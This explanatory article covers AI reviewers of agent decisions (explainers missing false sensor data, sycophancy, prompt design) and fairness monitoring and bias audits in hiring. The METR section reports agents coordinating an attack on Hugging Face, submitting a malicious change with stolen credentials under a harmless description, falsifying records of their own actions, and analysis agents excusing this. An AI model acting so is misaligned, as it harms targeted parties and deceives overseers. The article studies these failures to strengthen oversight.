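In the first test, they added 600 MW to every reading for ten hours. This error was about one and a half times the agent's usual one, chosen to stand out a little from normal noise without setting off a simple alarm. The agent's belief drifted further each hour until it was 490 MW off, and recovered within three hours of the last false reading. None of the 30 explanations flagged the problem, whether by pointing out a mismatch, calling the reading suspect or recommending a check. In the tenth hour, when true demand was 52,180 MW and the false reading was 52,780 MW, GPT-4o described the agent's decision to increase generation as "a routine response to a near-term demand uptick".

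In the second test, each model explained 20 actions that went in the wrong direction, such as cutting generation just before demand rose. The models received the usual data, plus wording that presented each action as the agent's deliberate choice.

| Model | False readings flagged | Wrong actions justified | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 of 10 | 16 of 20 | 58% to 92% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0 of 10 | 16 of 20 | 58% to 92% |
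| Gemini | 0 of 10 | 19 of 20 | 76% to 99% |

The difference between Gemini and the other two could be chance.

In one of these cases, the agent believed that demand was 49,120 MW, the latest reading was 49,840 MW and the forecast was 50,210 MW. These figures pointed to rising demand, but the agent cut generation. Claude explained that the agent was anticipating "a softer next-hour load relative to current generation". The prompt did not include current generation, so Claude had no basis for this comparison. Raval and colleagues conclude that the models cited the data correctly and that their only failure was not evaluating the action, but this example suggests that they sometimes invented evidence too.

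### How much the experiment proves

These models raised no flags in 30 explanations, but they may sometimes flag such errors. If the explanations were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run up to about 12%. But they all covered the same ten hours, so the uncertainty is greater.

Even a careful human probably could not have spotted the false readings from the same data. The models saw one hour at a time, and after the first hour the "previous belief" was already partly wrong. In the tenth hour, the forecast of 52,300 MW was 480 MW below the false reading. That gap was not unusual, because such forecasts were off by an average of 2,613 MW. Raval and colleagues did not run a simple statistical detector on the readings, and they acknowledge that the error may have been too small to trigger any sensible alarm.

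They describe the first test as unaffected by the prompt's wording. This seems wrong, because the prompt told the models not to focus on the maths, and they would have needed to focus on it to notice the error.

The wording matters even more in the second test. A model asked to explain why an agent chose an action follows its instructions by giving a reason. Raval and colleagues reply that companies write such prompts in practice. That is a good reason to study them, but it doesn't show how the models would respond to a better prompt. They did not run the obvious comparison of asking the models whether the action fitted the data. They also do not report how often the models justified correct actions, so we can't tell whether the models responded differently to right and wrong ones.

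The choice of cases is another weakness. The 200 hours cover only about eight days, the researchers did not record how they picked the 20 cases, and they wrote their formal definition of a wrong action after the experiment. They defined a wrong action as one where the agent's own planner rated an action in the opposite direction as better, but the paper does not explain why the agent didn't take the better-rated action. The actions were also tiny, at most 5 MW on a grid of about 50,000 MW.

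Finally, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus are old, and newer models that judge agents' behaviour instead of explaining it do much better. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026), the strongest ones caught most misbehaviour while wrongly flagging 5% of sound runs.

A company therefore can't use the experiment to estimate how often its own reviewer would fail. The experiment does show that, with a prompt like this one, the lack of a warning is very weak evidence that the data are sound. Raval and colleagues also found that text inside the data could steer the explainer, so a reviewer should treat everything in a résumé as material to check and never as instructions.

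### The same habit in a newer model

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). They could read only a small part themselves, so they had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, which cost about $400,000 in model use.

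According to METR, the analysis agents often uncritically accepted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. For example, one attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, it suggested that the first account might have overstated how serious the behaviour was. It reasoned that the other agents on the message board had approved the change and that, for all the attacker knew, the owner might have approved it too.

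METR doesn't report how often this happened, which makes its finding harder to compare with other results. But the investigators saw it during real work with a 2026 model, so the age of the models in the grid experiment can't be the whole explanation. The second analysis agent's reply also shows that asking the same model again may not help.

The investigators checked some of the analysis against outside evidence. To check whether they had nearly all the relevant transcripts, they took 100 random messages from the board and had an agent search for the action that had sent each one. It found the exact action for 93. They also asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions, and their reconstructed times were accurate to within seconds or a few minutes. These checks worked well for facts, but somebody had to read the transcript to tell whether a summary was too charitable.

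The transcripts were not fully reliable either, because in about 7% of them agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions, mostly as small experiments. A reviewer that reads only the trace has the same problem with such a record as the grid explainer had with the false readings.

METR reports that changing the prompts gave "somewhat better results". The investigators still believe that a competent human with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But no human team could have read so much material in the time available, so the investigators needed the AI analysis.

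### Ask whether the decision was justified

Asking the reviewer "Why did the decider reject her?" implies that there was a good reason, while "Was the rejection justified?" leaves that open. Language models tend to agree with whatever a user seems to believe, which is called sycophancy. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites a finding by Dubois and colleagues that models are least sycophantic when the user asks a question, more sycophantic when the user makes a statement, and most sycophantic when the user expresses conviction.

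A bad prompt for the hiring reviewer, modelled on the one for the grid, would be:

> You are an expert recruiter. The reader found four years of payroll experience, and the decider rejected the applicant. In one sentence, explain why the decider rejected her and what this means for the vacancy. Focus on the practical side, not the figures.

A better one would be:

> Assess whether the decider's verdict on this applicant was justified. It may have been right or wrong.
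>
> 1. Work out her years of payroll experience from the résumé and the job rule alone. Quote the lines you relied on, and say whether you would invite her, reject her or refer her to a recruiter.
> 2. List every difference between your figures and those of the reader, the scorer and the decider.
> 3. Compare the verdict with the best alternative, and give the facts in favour of each.
> 4. Answer "justified", "not justified" or "cannot tell", and name the fact that settles it.

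With the second prompt, the reviewer should find six years in the résumé at step 1 and notice at step 2 that the reader found four. Sending step 1 as a separate request without the worker agents' outputs is safest, because those outputs then can't influence the answer.

The prompt also avoids suggesting that the decision is faulty, as "Find the fault in this decision" would. A model could invent a fault as readily as a justification.

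An answer of "justified" means only that the file supports the verdict, not that the decider's stated reason was the real one.

Nobody seems to have tested this full prompt, but there is evidence for parts of it. The strongest comes from *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, where GPT-6 Luna was much better at answering a specific question about an explanation than at judging whether the reasons were correct. Its ratings of an explanation's overall quality were also more accurate when it gave them right after the specific question (AUROC 0.94) than in a separate request (0.89), which supports putting the general verdict last.

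The evidence for having the reviewer reach its own answer first is weaker. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, found that model judges rejected fewer wrong answers to questions about images when the answers came with a plausible explanation. Prompting 10 of the judges to decide conservatively increased their rejection of wrong answers by 25%, and prompting them to answer the question themselves first increased it by 13%. These are relative gains from a low starting point, since the full group of 14 judges had rejected only about 30% of wrong answers that came with persuasive explanations. The effect of the conservative instruction also varied widely between models. It raised the rejection rate by 22.7 percentage points for Gemma 3-12B but lowered it by 1.0 point for InternVL3.5-8B.

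Better instructions can reduce sycophancy considerably without removing it. In *FIGS* (2026), which measured sycophancy in conversations, a rewritten prompt lowered the rate from 27.4% to 8.2% for GPT-6 Astra and from 64.4% to 24.9% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A strictly factual prompt lowered it by a further 5 to 18 points, but made the models worse at acknowledging users' feelings. A reviewer doesn't need to do that, so the factual prompt would probably suit it better. These tests did not involve models reviewing other agents, so the improvement for a reviewer could be smaller.

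### Compare the decision with a real alternative

Raval and colleagues would first test a prompt that makes the explainer compare the chosen action with the next-best one. They suspect that all the failures they saw happen because the models produce a story without evaluating the situation. If so, a forced comparison should reduce all of them. They did not test this or any of their other proposed remedies.

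In the hiring example, the alternatives to rejecting an applicant are inviting her or passing her file to a recruiter. Comparing her with the weakest applicant the decider invited would also help. If that person has five years of experience and she has six, "too little experience" can't be a good reason to reject her.

But a model may invent a reason against the alternative as easily as it invents one for the decision. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) gives an example from a program that plans university courses. When a user asked why a programming course was not in the third semester, a language model answered that putting it there would break prerequisite rules. It had not checked, and the answer was false. The paper proposes having a solver work out the reasons and using the language model only to put them into words.

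*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* supports this division of labour. When an exact program gave three smaller models every reason for a denial, on average 95% of their explanations named facts that could reverse the decision if changed. No other prompt did as well. Just asking these models to tell the person what would have to change made almost no difference.

This works only where the rules are explicit. A program can check whether inviting the applicant would break the five-year rule, but not whether a rating of 58 is fairer than one of 71.

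### Give the reviewer an independent measurement

The grid explainer could not have learned true demand from any prompt. It needed a second source, such as an estimate from the company that runs the transmission network. In hiring, the résumé is the obvious source for checking the reader's figures. An application form where applicants enter their years of experience would be another, because it does not depend on any agent's reading of the résumé. To guard against falsified traces, the company should also take tool results directly from the tools' logs.

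Raval and colleagues proposed a second source but did not try it. The closest evidence comes from LogicTrack, which gained accuracy by checking a model's assumptions against the given facts.

With a second source, an ordinary statistical test can do some of the checking without a language model. Suppose the grid operator had an independent estimate of demand that was off by an average of 403 MW, like the agent's. If its errors followed a bell curve, their standard deviation would be about 505 MW, so a 600 MW discrepancy in a single hour would be common. But if the hourly errors were independent, their average over ten hours would have a standard deviation of only about 160 MW, and an average discrepancy of 600 MW would occur by chance less than once in 5,000 such periods. Real errors tend to last for several hours, so an actual test would be less sensitive, but it might still have caught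 the discrepancy that the explainers missed.

Comparing the readings with the agent's own belief would have worked much less well. In the tenth hour, the false reading was 600 MW above true demand but only 140 MW above the agent's updated belief, because the belief itself included most of the error.

The company could run a similar test on the reader's output. Say applicants for payroll jobs have an average of 6 years' experience, with a standard deviation of 4. The average for a batch of 100 should fall between about 5.2 and 6.8 years 95% of the time. If a software update makes the reader skip everyone's latest job and the average drops to 4.5, a simple program can flag the change. The program would not detect a single misread résumé, so the company would still need to check individual résumés.

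### Test the reviewer on reversed decisions

A company can test its own reviewer for this habit without knowing which decisions were right. It could show the reviewer each of 100 applicants' files twice, once with a rejection and once with an invitation, each time with a note supporting the decision. Both decisions may be defensible for a few borderline applicants, but if the reviewer answers "justified" to both for 60 of the 100, it is mostly approving whatever it is shown.

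A reviewer could pass this test and still accept the reader's mistakes. The company should also change the reader's figure in 50 files that recruiters have already checked, leave another 50 unchanged, and count the reviewer's flags in each group. Running the bad prompt and the better one on the same 100 files would show whether the reviewer catches more errors with the new wording or only raises more false alarms.

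## How to monitor fairness over many decisions

Suppose the decider invites 150 of the 500 men who apply but only 125 of the 500 women. The reviewer can't see this gap in any single trace, so it has to keep a short record of every decision.

The trace is not enough because it doesn't record the applicant's sex, ethnicity or age. The company has to collect this information separately and keep it where the worker agents cannot see it. The reviewer should store the job, rating, decision, date and version of each agent alongside it. The reviewer should also include a field for an outcome, such as whether the person did the job well, which is known only months later, if at all.

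### Three definitions of equal treatment

In the formulas below, A = 1 means the decider invites the applicant, and Y = 1 means the applicant can do the job. S is the rating written as a probability, and G is the group. The bar means "given", so P(A = 1 | G = women) is the probability that a woman gets an invitation.

- *Equal selection rates*, or demographic parity: men and women are equally likely to get an invitation.
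 P(A = 1 | G = men) = P(A = 1 | G = women)
- *Equal error rates*, or equalized odds: among people who can do the job, men and women are equally likely to get an invitation, and the same is true among people who can't.
 P(A = 1 | Y = y, G = men) = P(A = 1 | Y = y, G = women), for y = 1 and y = 0
- *Calibration*: a rating means the same for everyone. Of the men rated 0.8, 80% can do the job, and so can 80% of the women rated 0.8.
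 P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = men) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = women) = s, for every rating s

Real rates are almost never exactly equal, so a company also has to set a tolerance, such as five percentage points. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. Its error rates for Black and white Americans were very different.

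### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

Suppose the scorer has only two ratings, "strong" (0.8) and "weak" (0.2), and the decider invites everyone rated strong. Half of the applicants in group A can do the job, compared with 32% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Rated strong and invited | 50 | 20 |
| Of these, able to do the job | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
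| Rated weak and rejected | 50 | 80 |
| Of these, able to do the job | 10 (20%) | 16 (20%) |
| Share of able people rejected | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| Share of unable people invited | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |

The ratings are perfectly calibrated, yet an able person in group B is two and a half times as likely to be rejected as one in group A.

Now suppose another scorer had the same error rates in both groups, so that the decider rejected 20% of able people and invited 20% of the others in each group. The decider would invite about 26 able people and 14 others from group B. Only 65% of the people invited from group B could do the job, compared with 80% from group A, so "strong" would no longer mean the same for both groups.

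The reason is the formula for the share of invited people who are able:

share able = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F).

Here p is the share of able people in the group, T is the share of able people who get an invitation, and F is the share of unable people who get one. If T and F are the same for both groups but p differs, the result must differ too, unless the decider never invites an unable person (F = 0). With more than two possible ratings, the error rates could match by coincidence, but a company can't count on that.

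Data can't settle which definition to use, so the company's management has to choose one. Equal error rates give qualified people the same risk of being wrongly rejected, whatever their group. Calibration matters more if recruiters read the ratings and act on them. Equal selection rates are the easiest to check because this requires no data on outcomes, but this definition treats a gap as unfair even if the groups' qualifications differ. The company should choose before it sees the results. It should also write the definition into the reviewer's instructions, because a language model asked only whether the decisions were "fair" might use any of the three without specifying which.

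### A monitor that updates after each decision

A runtime fairness monitor is a small program that estimates the gap between two groups while the system is in use. *Algorithmic Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2025) explains the method by treating each group as a coin that lands heads for an invitation and tails for a rejection. The monitor estimates the difference between the two coins' chances of landing heads.

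1. *Read one decision.* The monitor receives the applicant's group and x, which is 1 for an invitation and 0 for a rejection.
2. *Update that group's rate.* After t decisions, the new rate is Rₜ = (xₜ + (t − 1)Rₜ₋₁) / t. If the decider has invited 3 of 9 women and then invites the tenth, the rate becomes (1 + 9 × 1/3) / 10 = 40%. The monitor needs to store only the old rate and the count.
3. *Calculate a margin of error.* A standard formula, Hoeffding's bound, gives ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2t), where δ is the accepted chance of being wrong.
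4. *Output an interval for the gap.* The monitor subtracts one rate from the other and adds the two margins. For a 95% interval, each group gets half of the 5% chance of error, so δ = 0.025.

If the decider invites 150 of 500 men and 125 of 500 women, the gap between the two invitation rates is 5 percentage points. Each rate has a margin of 6.6 points, so the interval for the gap runs from about −8 to 18 points. The monitor therefore can't determine whether the decider favours men, favours women or treats them equally.

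The company should raise an alarm only if the whole interval lies outside its tolerance. It can report that the rates are close enough only if the whole interval lies inside it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive, and recruiters should not read the lack of an alarm as a sign that the decisions are fair.

The calculation takes little computing time. In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) ran monitors on simulated bank loans and college admissions, and each update took less than a millisecond. A monitor for error rates works in the same way but can update only once the outcomes are known.

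Cano and colleagues also describe "enforcers", which change decisions to keep a rate within a target range. The simplest gives the next person a yes if the running rate is at or below the target and a no if it is above, whoever that person is. More careful versions change a decision only when the target is at risk. But overruling a hiring decision because of someone's sex would itself be unfair to that person and would probably break employment law, so in hiring the program should raise an alarm and leave the correction to people.

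### How many applicants it takes

Suppose the decider invites 30% of men and 25% of women. The usual way to calculate a 95% interval is the normal approximation, which treats the errors as following a bell curve. With n people in each group, the interval excludes zero when

1.96 × √((0.30 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.75) / n) < 0.05,

which requires about 610 people per group.

With Hoeffding's bound, the two margins must add up to less than 0.05. Each must therefore be under 0.025, which means n must be more than ln(80) / (2 × 0.025²), or about 3,500. Henzinger and colleagues reduce this number by pairing each man's decision with a woman's and averaging the differences, which gives one margin instead of two. By their formula, about 2,950 people per group are enough.

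Hoeffding's bound needs more people than the normal approximation because it is valid for any sample size and any invitation rate. The normal approximation can be badly wrong with small samples or very low rates, but it is good enough for groups of several hundred and rates around 25%. Both methods assume that the decisions are independent and that the rates stay the same. A fixed number of interview slots breaks the first assumption, because each invitation leaves fewer slots for everyone else.

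Even 610 people per group is too few for reliable detection. If the true rates are 30% and 25%, the observed gap will fall below 5 points about half the time, and the company would then miss the difference. The company would need about 1,250 people per group to detect it 80% of the time.

### Why frequent checks need wider intervals

A 95% interval has a 5% chance of being wrong each time the company checks. If there is no real gap and the company tests a new batch of applicants every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. If the monitor adds each decision to a running total, the risk grows more slowly because successive estimates share data. But it keeps growing, and Cano and colleagues point out that an interval designed for a single check will almost certainly be wrong at some point if the monitor runs forever.

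They therefore give a second formula, with a margin wide enough for all the intervals to be right at once with the chosen probability:

ε = √(1.1 × (2 ln(π ln(t) / √6) + ln(2/δ)) / t).

| Method | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation, one look | 610 |
| Normal approximation, four planned looks | 990 |
| Hoeffding's bound on pairs, one look | 2,950 |
| Hoeffding's bound for each group, one look | 3,500 |
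| Wider interval, a look after every decision | 16,600 |

Four planned checks a year are probably best for most employers. The employer divides the 5% chance of error equally among the four checks and ignores the running figures between them. The wider confidence interval suits systems that make thousands of decisions a day, because waiting three months for a check could harm many people.

### The four-fifths rule

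US federal agencies published the four-fifths rule in 1978 as a rule of thumb for hiring. If a group's selection rate is less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate, the agencies generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages that group. A company with selection rates of 30% and 25% passes, because the ratio is 0.83.

The ratio does not depend on the number of applicants, so it can lead to a different conclusion from the interval. The intervals below use the normal approximation, which is rough for groups of 20.

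| Men invited | Women invited | Ratio | Four-fifths rule | 95% interval for the gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 0.67 | Fails | −17 to 37 |
| 60 of 500 | 40 of 500 | 0.67 | Fails | 0.3 to 7.7 |
| 150 of 500 | 125 of 500 | 0.83 | Passes | −0.5 to 10.5 |
| 3,000 of 10,000 | 2,500 of 10,000 | 0.83 | Passes | 3.8 to 6.2 |

In the top row, the company fails the four-fifths rule even though two invitations could have gone differently by chance. The company in the bottom row passes, although the decider invited 500 fewer women than men, a gap far too large to be chance. Under the same federal guidelines, a gap small enough to pass the rule can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, so passing does not rule out a legal problem. The reviewer should report the ratio and the interval together.

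### FairMon

FairMon, which its developers presented in September 2026, lets a company write a fairness rule in one line and follow the rates on a live chart. For the hiring example, the rule could be:

`trigger abs(invited.prob(given: man) - invited.prob(given: woman)) > 0.05`

FairMon issues a warning whenever the two invitation rates differ by more than five percentage points. The user can limit the calculation to a recent period, such as the last 90 days. When there are few cases, FairMon can also pull the estimate towards an expected rate. For example, if the decider rejects the first woman, the invitation rate for women is 0%, but one case is too few for a useful estimate. Adding 20 imaginary women with a 30% invitation rate would make the rate 6 out of 21, or 29%.

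Baumeister and colleagues tested FairMon on the COMPAS data. The program had to wait up to two years to see whether each person reoffended before counting the prediction as right or wrong. Their new commands shortened the rule for this from 30 lines to 13.

FairMon also monitored real decisions by the Google Play Store. EU law requires very large online platforms to file a statement of reasons for each moderation decision in a public database. FairMon compared the share of these decisions that the store made automatically in Italian, English and German in December 2025. The share was consistently above 90% for Italian and English, but for German it varied a lot and often fell below 80%. At weekends it came close to 100% for German too.

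Baumeister and colleagues suggest that Google may have too few moderators who speak some languages. The weekend pattern is consistent with human staff handling much of the German content on working days. But the share of automated decisions does not show whether users were treated unfairly, because automated decisions could be better or worse than human ones. The case study shows that the program can find a pattern worth investigating in a large public database.

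FairMon's main weakness for hiring is that its standard rules compare estimated rates without an interval. Suppose the decider is equally likely to invite men and women, at a rate of 30%, and the company has 200 male and 200 female applicants in a quarter. The observed rates would still differ by more than five points more than 25% of the time, and FairMon would raise a false alarm each time. The company should therefore calculate an interval before acting on a warning.

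### Missing data and small groups

Many applicants don't state their sex, ethnicity or age. Suppose 400 men and 400 women state their sex, and 30% of the men and 25% of the women are invited. Another 100 men and 100 women leave the question blank, and 50 of these 200 people are invited. The true gap could be anywhere from 14 points in favour of men, if all 50 are men, to 6 points in favour of women, if all 50 are women. The reviewer should report how many answers are missing and not assume that applicants who left the question blank resemble those who answered it.

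Guessing sex from first names would fill in the missing values but understate the gap. If the guess is wrong for 10% of men and 10% of women, a true gap of 5 points shrinks to 4, and detecting it takes about 960 people per group instead of about 610.

Comparing only men with women, or only one ethnic group with another, can also hide unfairness. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and the decider invites 40 white women, 20 Black women, 20 white men and 40 Black men. The invitation rate is 30% for women, men, Black applicants and white applicants, but a Black woman is half as likely to be invited as a white woman.

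The company should therefore check combinations of traits, but the groups quickly become small. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and two age bands make 20 groups. With 1,000 applicants, the average group has 50 people, and the interval for a gap between two such groups is about 17 percentage points either way. Comparing 19 groups with the largest one would produce about one false alarm on average, even if the decider treated everyone equally. Pooling several years of data helps if the agents have not changed. For groups that remain too small, matched-pair tests are more useful because the company can create as many pairs as it needs.

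Pooling different jobs can also show a gap between men and women that doesn't exist within any one job. Say the company invites half of the applicants for payroll clerk and a tenth of those for finance director, with the same rates for men and women in each job. If 300 men and 100 women apply to be clerks, and 100 men and 300 women apply to be director, the company invites 40% of the men and 20% of the women overall. The reviewer should compare people who applied for the same job before it combines the results.

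### When applicants or agents change

A running average is slow to show a change. Suppose the decider invites 30% of the first 2,000 women, and then a new version of the scorer cuts the rate to 20%. After 200 more women, the running average is still 29%. An average over only the latest 200 women would be 20%, with a margin of error of about 5.5 points. Recent data show changes sooner but give less precise estimates, so the company should keep both figures and start a new count whenever it replaces an agent.

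A monitor can give a reliable interval for a system's long-run rate only under some assumption about how the system can change, because the system could start behaving differently after the last check. Cano and colleagues give the example of two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one 10%, with rare switches between them. A monitor designed for a constant rate could record many flips of the first coin and report a strong bias towards heads with high confidence, although the long-run average is 50%.

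The monitor for such systems needs a rough estimate of how many decisions it takes for the starting point to stop mattering. If it takes ten, the monitor's formula requires 90 times as many observations as the ordinary one, and few employers would ever have that many.

Decisions can also change who applies. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) discusses a bank that lends to equal shares of the eligible people in two groups. If many borrowers in the poorer group default, that group's average credit score falls and the gap between the groups grows. The monitor can track this gap only if it is given a formula for how much each repayment or default shifts a group's average. An employer has no such formula. If women stop applying because they expect a rejection, the invitation rates may still look equal, so the reviewer should also track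 how many people from each group apply.

### When the measure of truth is biased

To check error rates and calibration, the company needs to know which applicants could have done the job. But an employer doesn't see the work of people it rejected, just as a bank doesn't find out whether someone would have repaid a loan it refused. Cano and colleagues use the example of a bank to note that research on fairness often assumes the true outcome becomes known whatever the decision.

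The company could ask recruiters to reassess a sample of rejected applicants, but the recruiters may share the decider's bias. Suppose 60 men and 60 women can do the job, and the decider invites 48 of the men (80%) and 36 of the women (60%). If recruiters wrongly mark 15 of the 24 able women it rejected as unable, only 45 women count as able. The monitor then calculates the rate for women as 36 out of 45, or 80%, and reports no gap.

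A work test that assessors mark without knowing the applicant's name would be a better measure. The company could give it to everyone it invites and to a random sample of those it would otherwise reject. The test might be biased too, but its errors are less likely to match the decider's.

### What bias-audit law requires

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that substantially help employers decide whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

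The audit reports each group's selection rate and its "impact ratio", which is that rate divided by the highest rate of any group. For a tool that gives ratings, the auditor uses the share of each group rated above the median instead of the selection rate. The audit covers sex, ethnicity and combinations of the two, but not age or disability.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and comply, though it might still be breaking discrimination law. The audit is also only yearly, so it could miss the effect of a new scorer for months.

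Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that violations of the law carry daily penalties of up to $1,500, but that a state comptroller's audit criticised its enforcement in December 2025. Mills also reports that since October 2026 employers in Connecticut can't use AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

Disparate impact is the idea that an employer can be liable for unequal results it did not intend. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* by Mills (2026) describes a federal memo from June 2026 arguing that enforcing this idea contradicts Title VII, the main US law against discrimination at work. The memo does not change the law, and private lawsuits over disparate impact continue.

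### The Workday case

The best-known of these lawsuits is *Mobley v. Workday*, against a company whose software many large employers use for hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023 after applying for more than 100 jobs through the software and getting none. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), which relays a Reuters report in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, says the judge allowed claims of disparate impact but rejected claims that Workday intended to discriminate.

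In May 2025, the court let the age claim go ahead on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over across the country. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) stresses that Mobley had to meet only a lenient standard at this step. In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked for a full class action, which would also cover race, sex and disability.

Workday opposed this on 10 November 2026 and asked the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. As of early December 2026, the court had not decided whether the software discriminates.

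Workday told Fortune (2025) that its tools are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability. Such tools can still produce unequal results, because a penalty for something like career gaps can put one group at a disadvantage.

The dispute also shows how hard that comparison is without the right records. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues in its filings that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the case data contained no ages. Workday also argues that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Comparing employers with and without a feature is a sensible way to test its effect, but these reports come from people who joined the lawsuit, so they can't show what share of all applicants each employer rejected.

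Employers hold most of the missing data. According to *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026), the court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data because the data belongs to the customers. The court also ruled that the claims against Workday cover what Workday's own AI does, not screening by criteria that an employer chose. A company that rents its scorer should therefore run its own monitor and record which features and criteria it used for each job.

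## How to test for discrimination with matched cases

A gap between men's and women's invitation rates doesn't show what caused it, because the men and women who apply may also differ in experience or education. The two résumés in a matched pair differ only in a cue such as the applicant's name. If the decider consistently invites one and rejects the other, qualifications can't be the reason.

Economists developed this method to test human employers. In the best-known experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with typically white names got 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names (described in Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*).

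### Running the test

1. *Choose the résumés.* They should be for the job in question and include many borderline applicants. An outstanding applicant probably gets an invitation under any name, so her résumé can't reveal a small preference.
2. *Change only the cue.* The new name has to appear everywhere the old one did, including the email address and any reference letter. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes a chain of agents that writes such résumés automatically, changing one trait at a time.
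3. *Run each version several times.* Each run needs a separate session, so that no agent sees both versions.
4. *Compare the results at every stage.* The reader's facts, the scorer's rating and the decider's verdict should all stay the same. The first one that changes shows where the problem starts.

A name can suggest a person's education, income and citizenship as well as their sex and ethnicity, as Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Before a Human Reads the Name*. A scorer that rates Emily above Lakisha may therefore be responding partly to assumed social class. Using many names for each group at least prevents one unusual name from deciding the result. Keita and colleagues used 670 or more full names per group.

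The model may also miss the cue. When Keita and colleagues asked models which group an applicant belonged to, the models identified the Black, Asian, Arab and Hispanic versions almost every time but the white versions only 8% of the time. For most of the white versions they missed, they answered that they couldn't tell. The company should ask its own model the same question before concluding that a cue has no effect.

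A single changed answer may be due to chance. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had models score Japanese résumés at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model pick its most likely next word each time. When they removed the names, the male and female versions became identical, yet about 17% of these pairs still got different scores. The company should therefore also run some unchanged résumés twice to see how often the verdict changes anyway.

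### An example with 1,000 pairs

Suppose the company makes 1,000 pairs, each with one version under a man's name and one under a woman's, and records one verdict per version.

| | Woman's version invited | Woman's version rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man's version invited | 270 | 40 | 310 |
| Man's version rejected | 20 | 670 | 690 |
| Total | 290 | 710 | 1,000 |

The decider invites 31% of the men's versions and 29% of the women's, a gap of 2 percentage points. The gap comes entirely from the 60 pairs with different verdicts. In the other 940 pairs, both versions get the same verdict, so these pairs add equally to both rates.

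If the decider had no preference, each of the 60 differing pairs would be like a coin toss, equally likely to favour the man or the woman. We would expect 30 each way, with a standard deviation of about 3.9. The actual result of 40 is 2.6 standard deviations above that. McNemar's test does this calculation directly:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = (40 − 20) / √60 ≈ 2.6.

Here b is the number of pairs that favour one version, and c is the number that favour the other. A result at least this lopsided would occur by chance about once in 100 tests. Gao and colleagues use a slightly stricter form of the test that subtracts 1 from the difference between b and c, which gives a z of 2.45.

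If the company compared 1,000 unrelated men with 1,000 unrelated women instead of using matched pairs, it would miss the gap. Rates of 31% and 29% would give a z of only about 1.0, because differences between the applicants add so much noise. To have an 80% chance of detecting this gap, the company would need about 8,200 people in each group, but only about 1,200 matched pairs.

The 940 matching pairs still affect the size of the gap. If the company had tested 10,000 pairs and found the same 60 differences, z would still be 2.6, but the gap would be only 0.2 points.

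If the company runs each version five times, it can use the majority verdict for each, but the runs still count as one pair because they all come from the same résumé.

### What recent audits found

Gao and colleagues gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of invented applicants for about 6,000 real entry-level job adverts. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a typically white name and the other a typically Black one. The models answered only "yes" or "no" when asked whether each applicant should get a phone interview. The table shows five of the models.

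| Model | Only white name invited | Only Black name invited | Gap in points | Pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 953 | 443 | 2.1 for white names | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 1,460 | 2,183 | 3.0 for Black names | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b (2025) | 1,382 | 1,421 | 0.2 for Black names (could be chance) | 11.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B (2026) | 193 | 354 | 0.7 for Black names | 2.3% |
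| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 871 | 904 | 0.1 for Black names (could be chance) | 7.4% |

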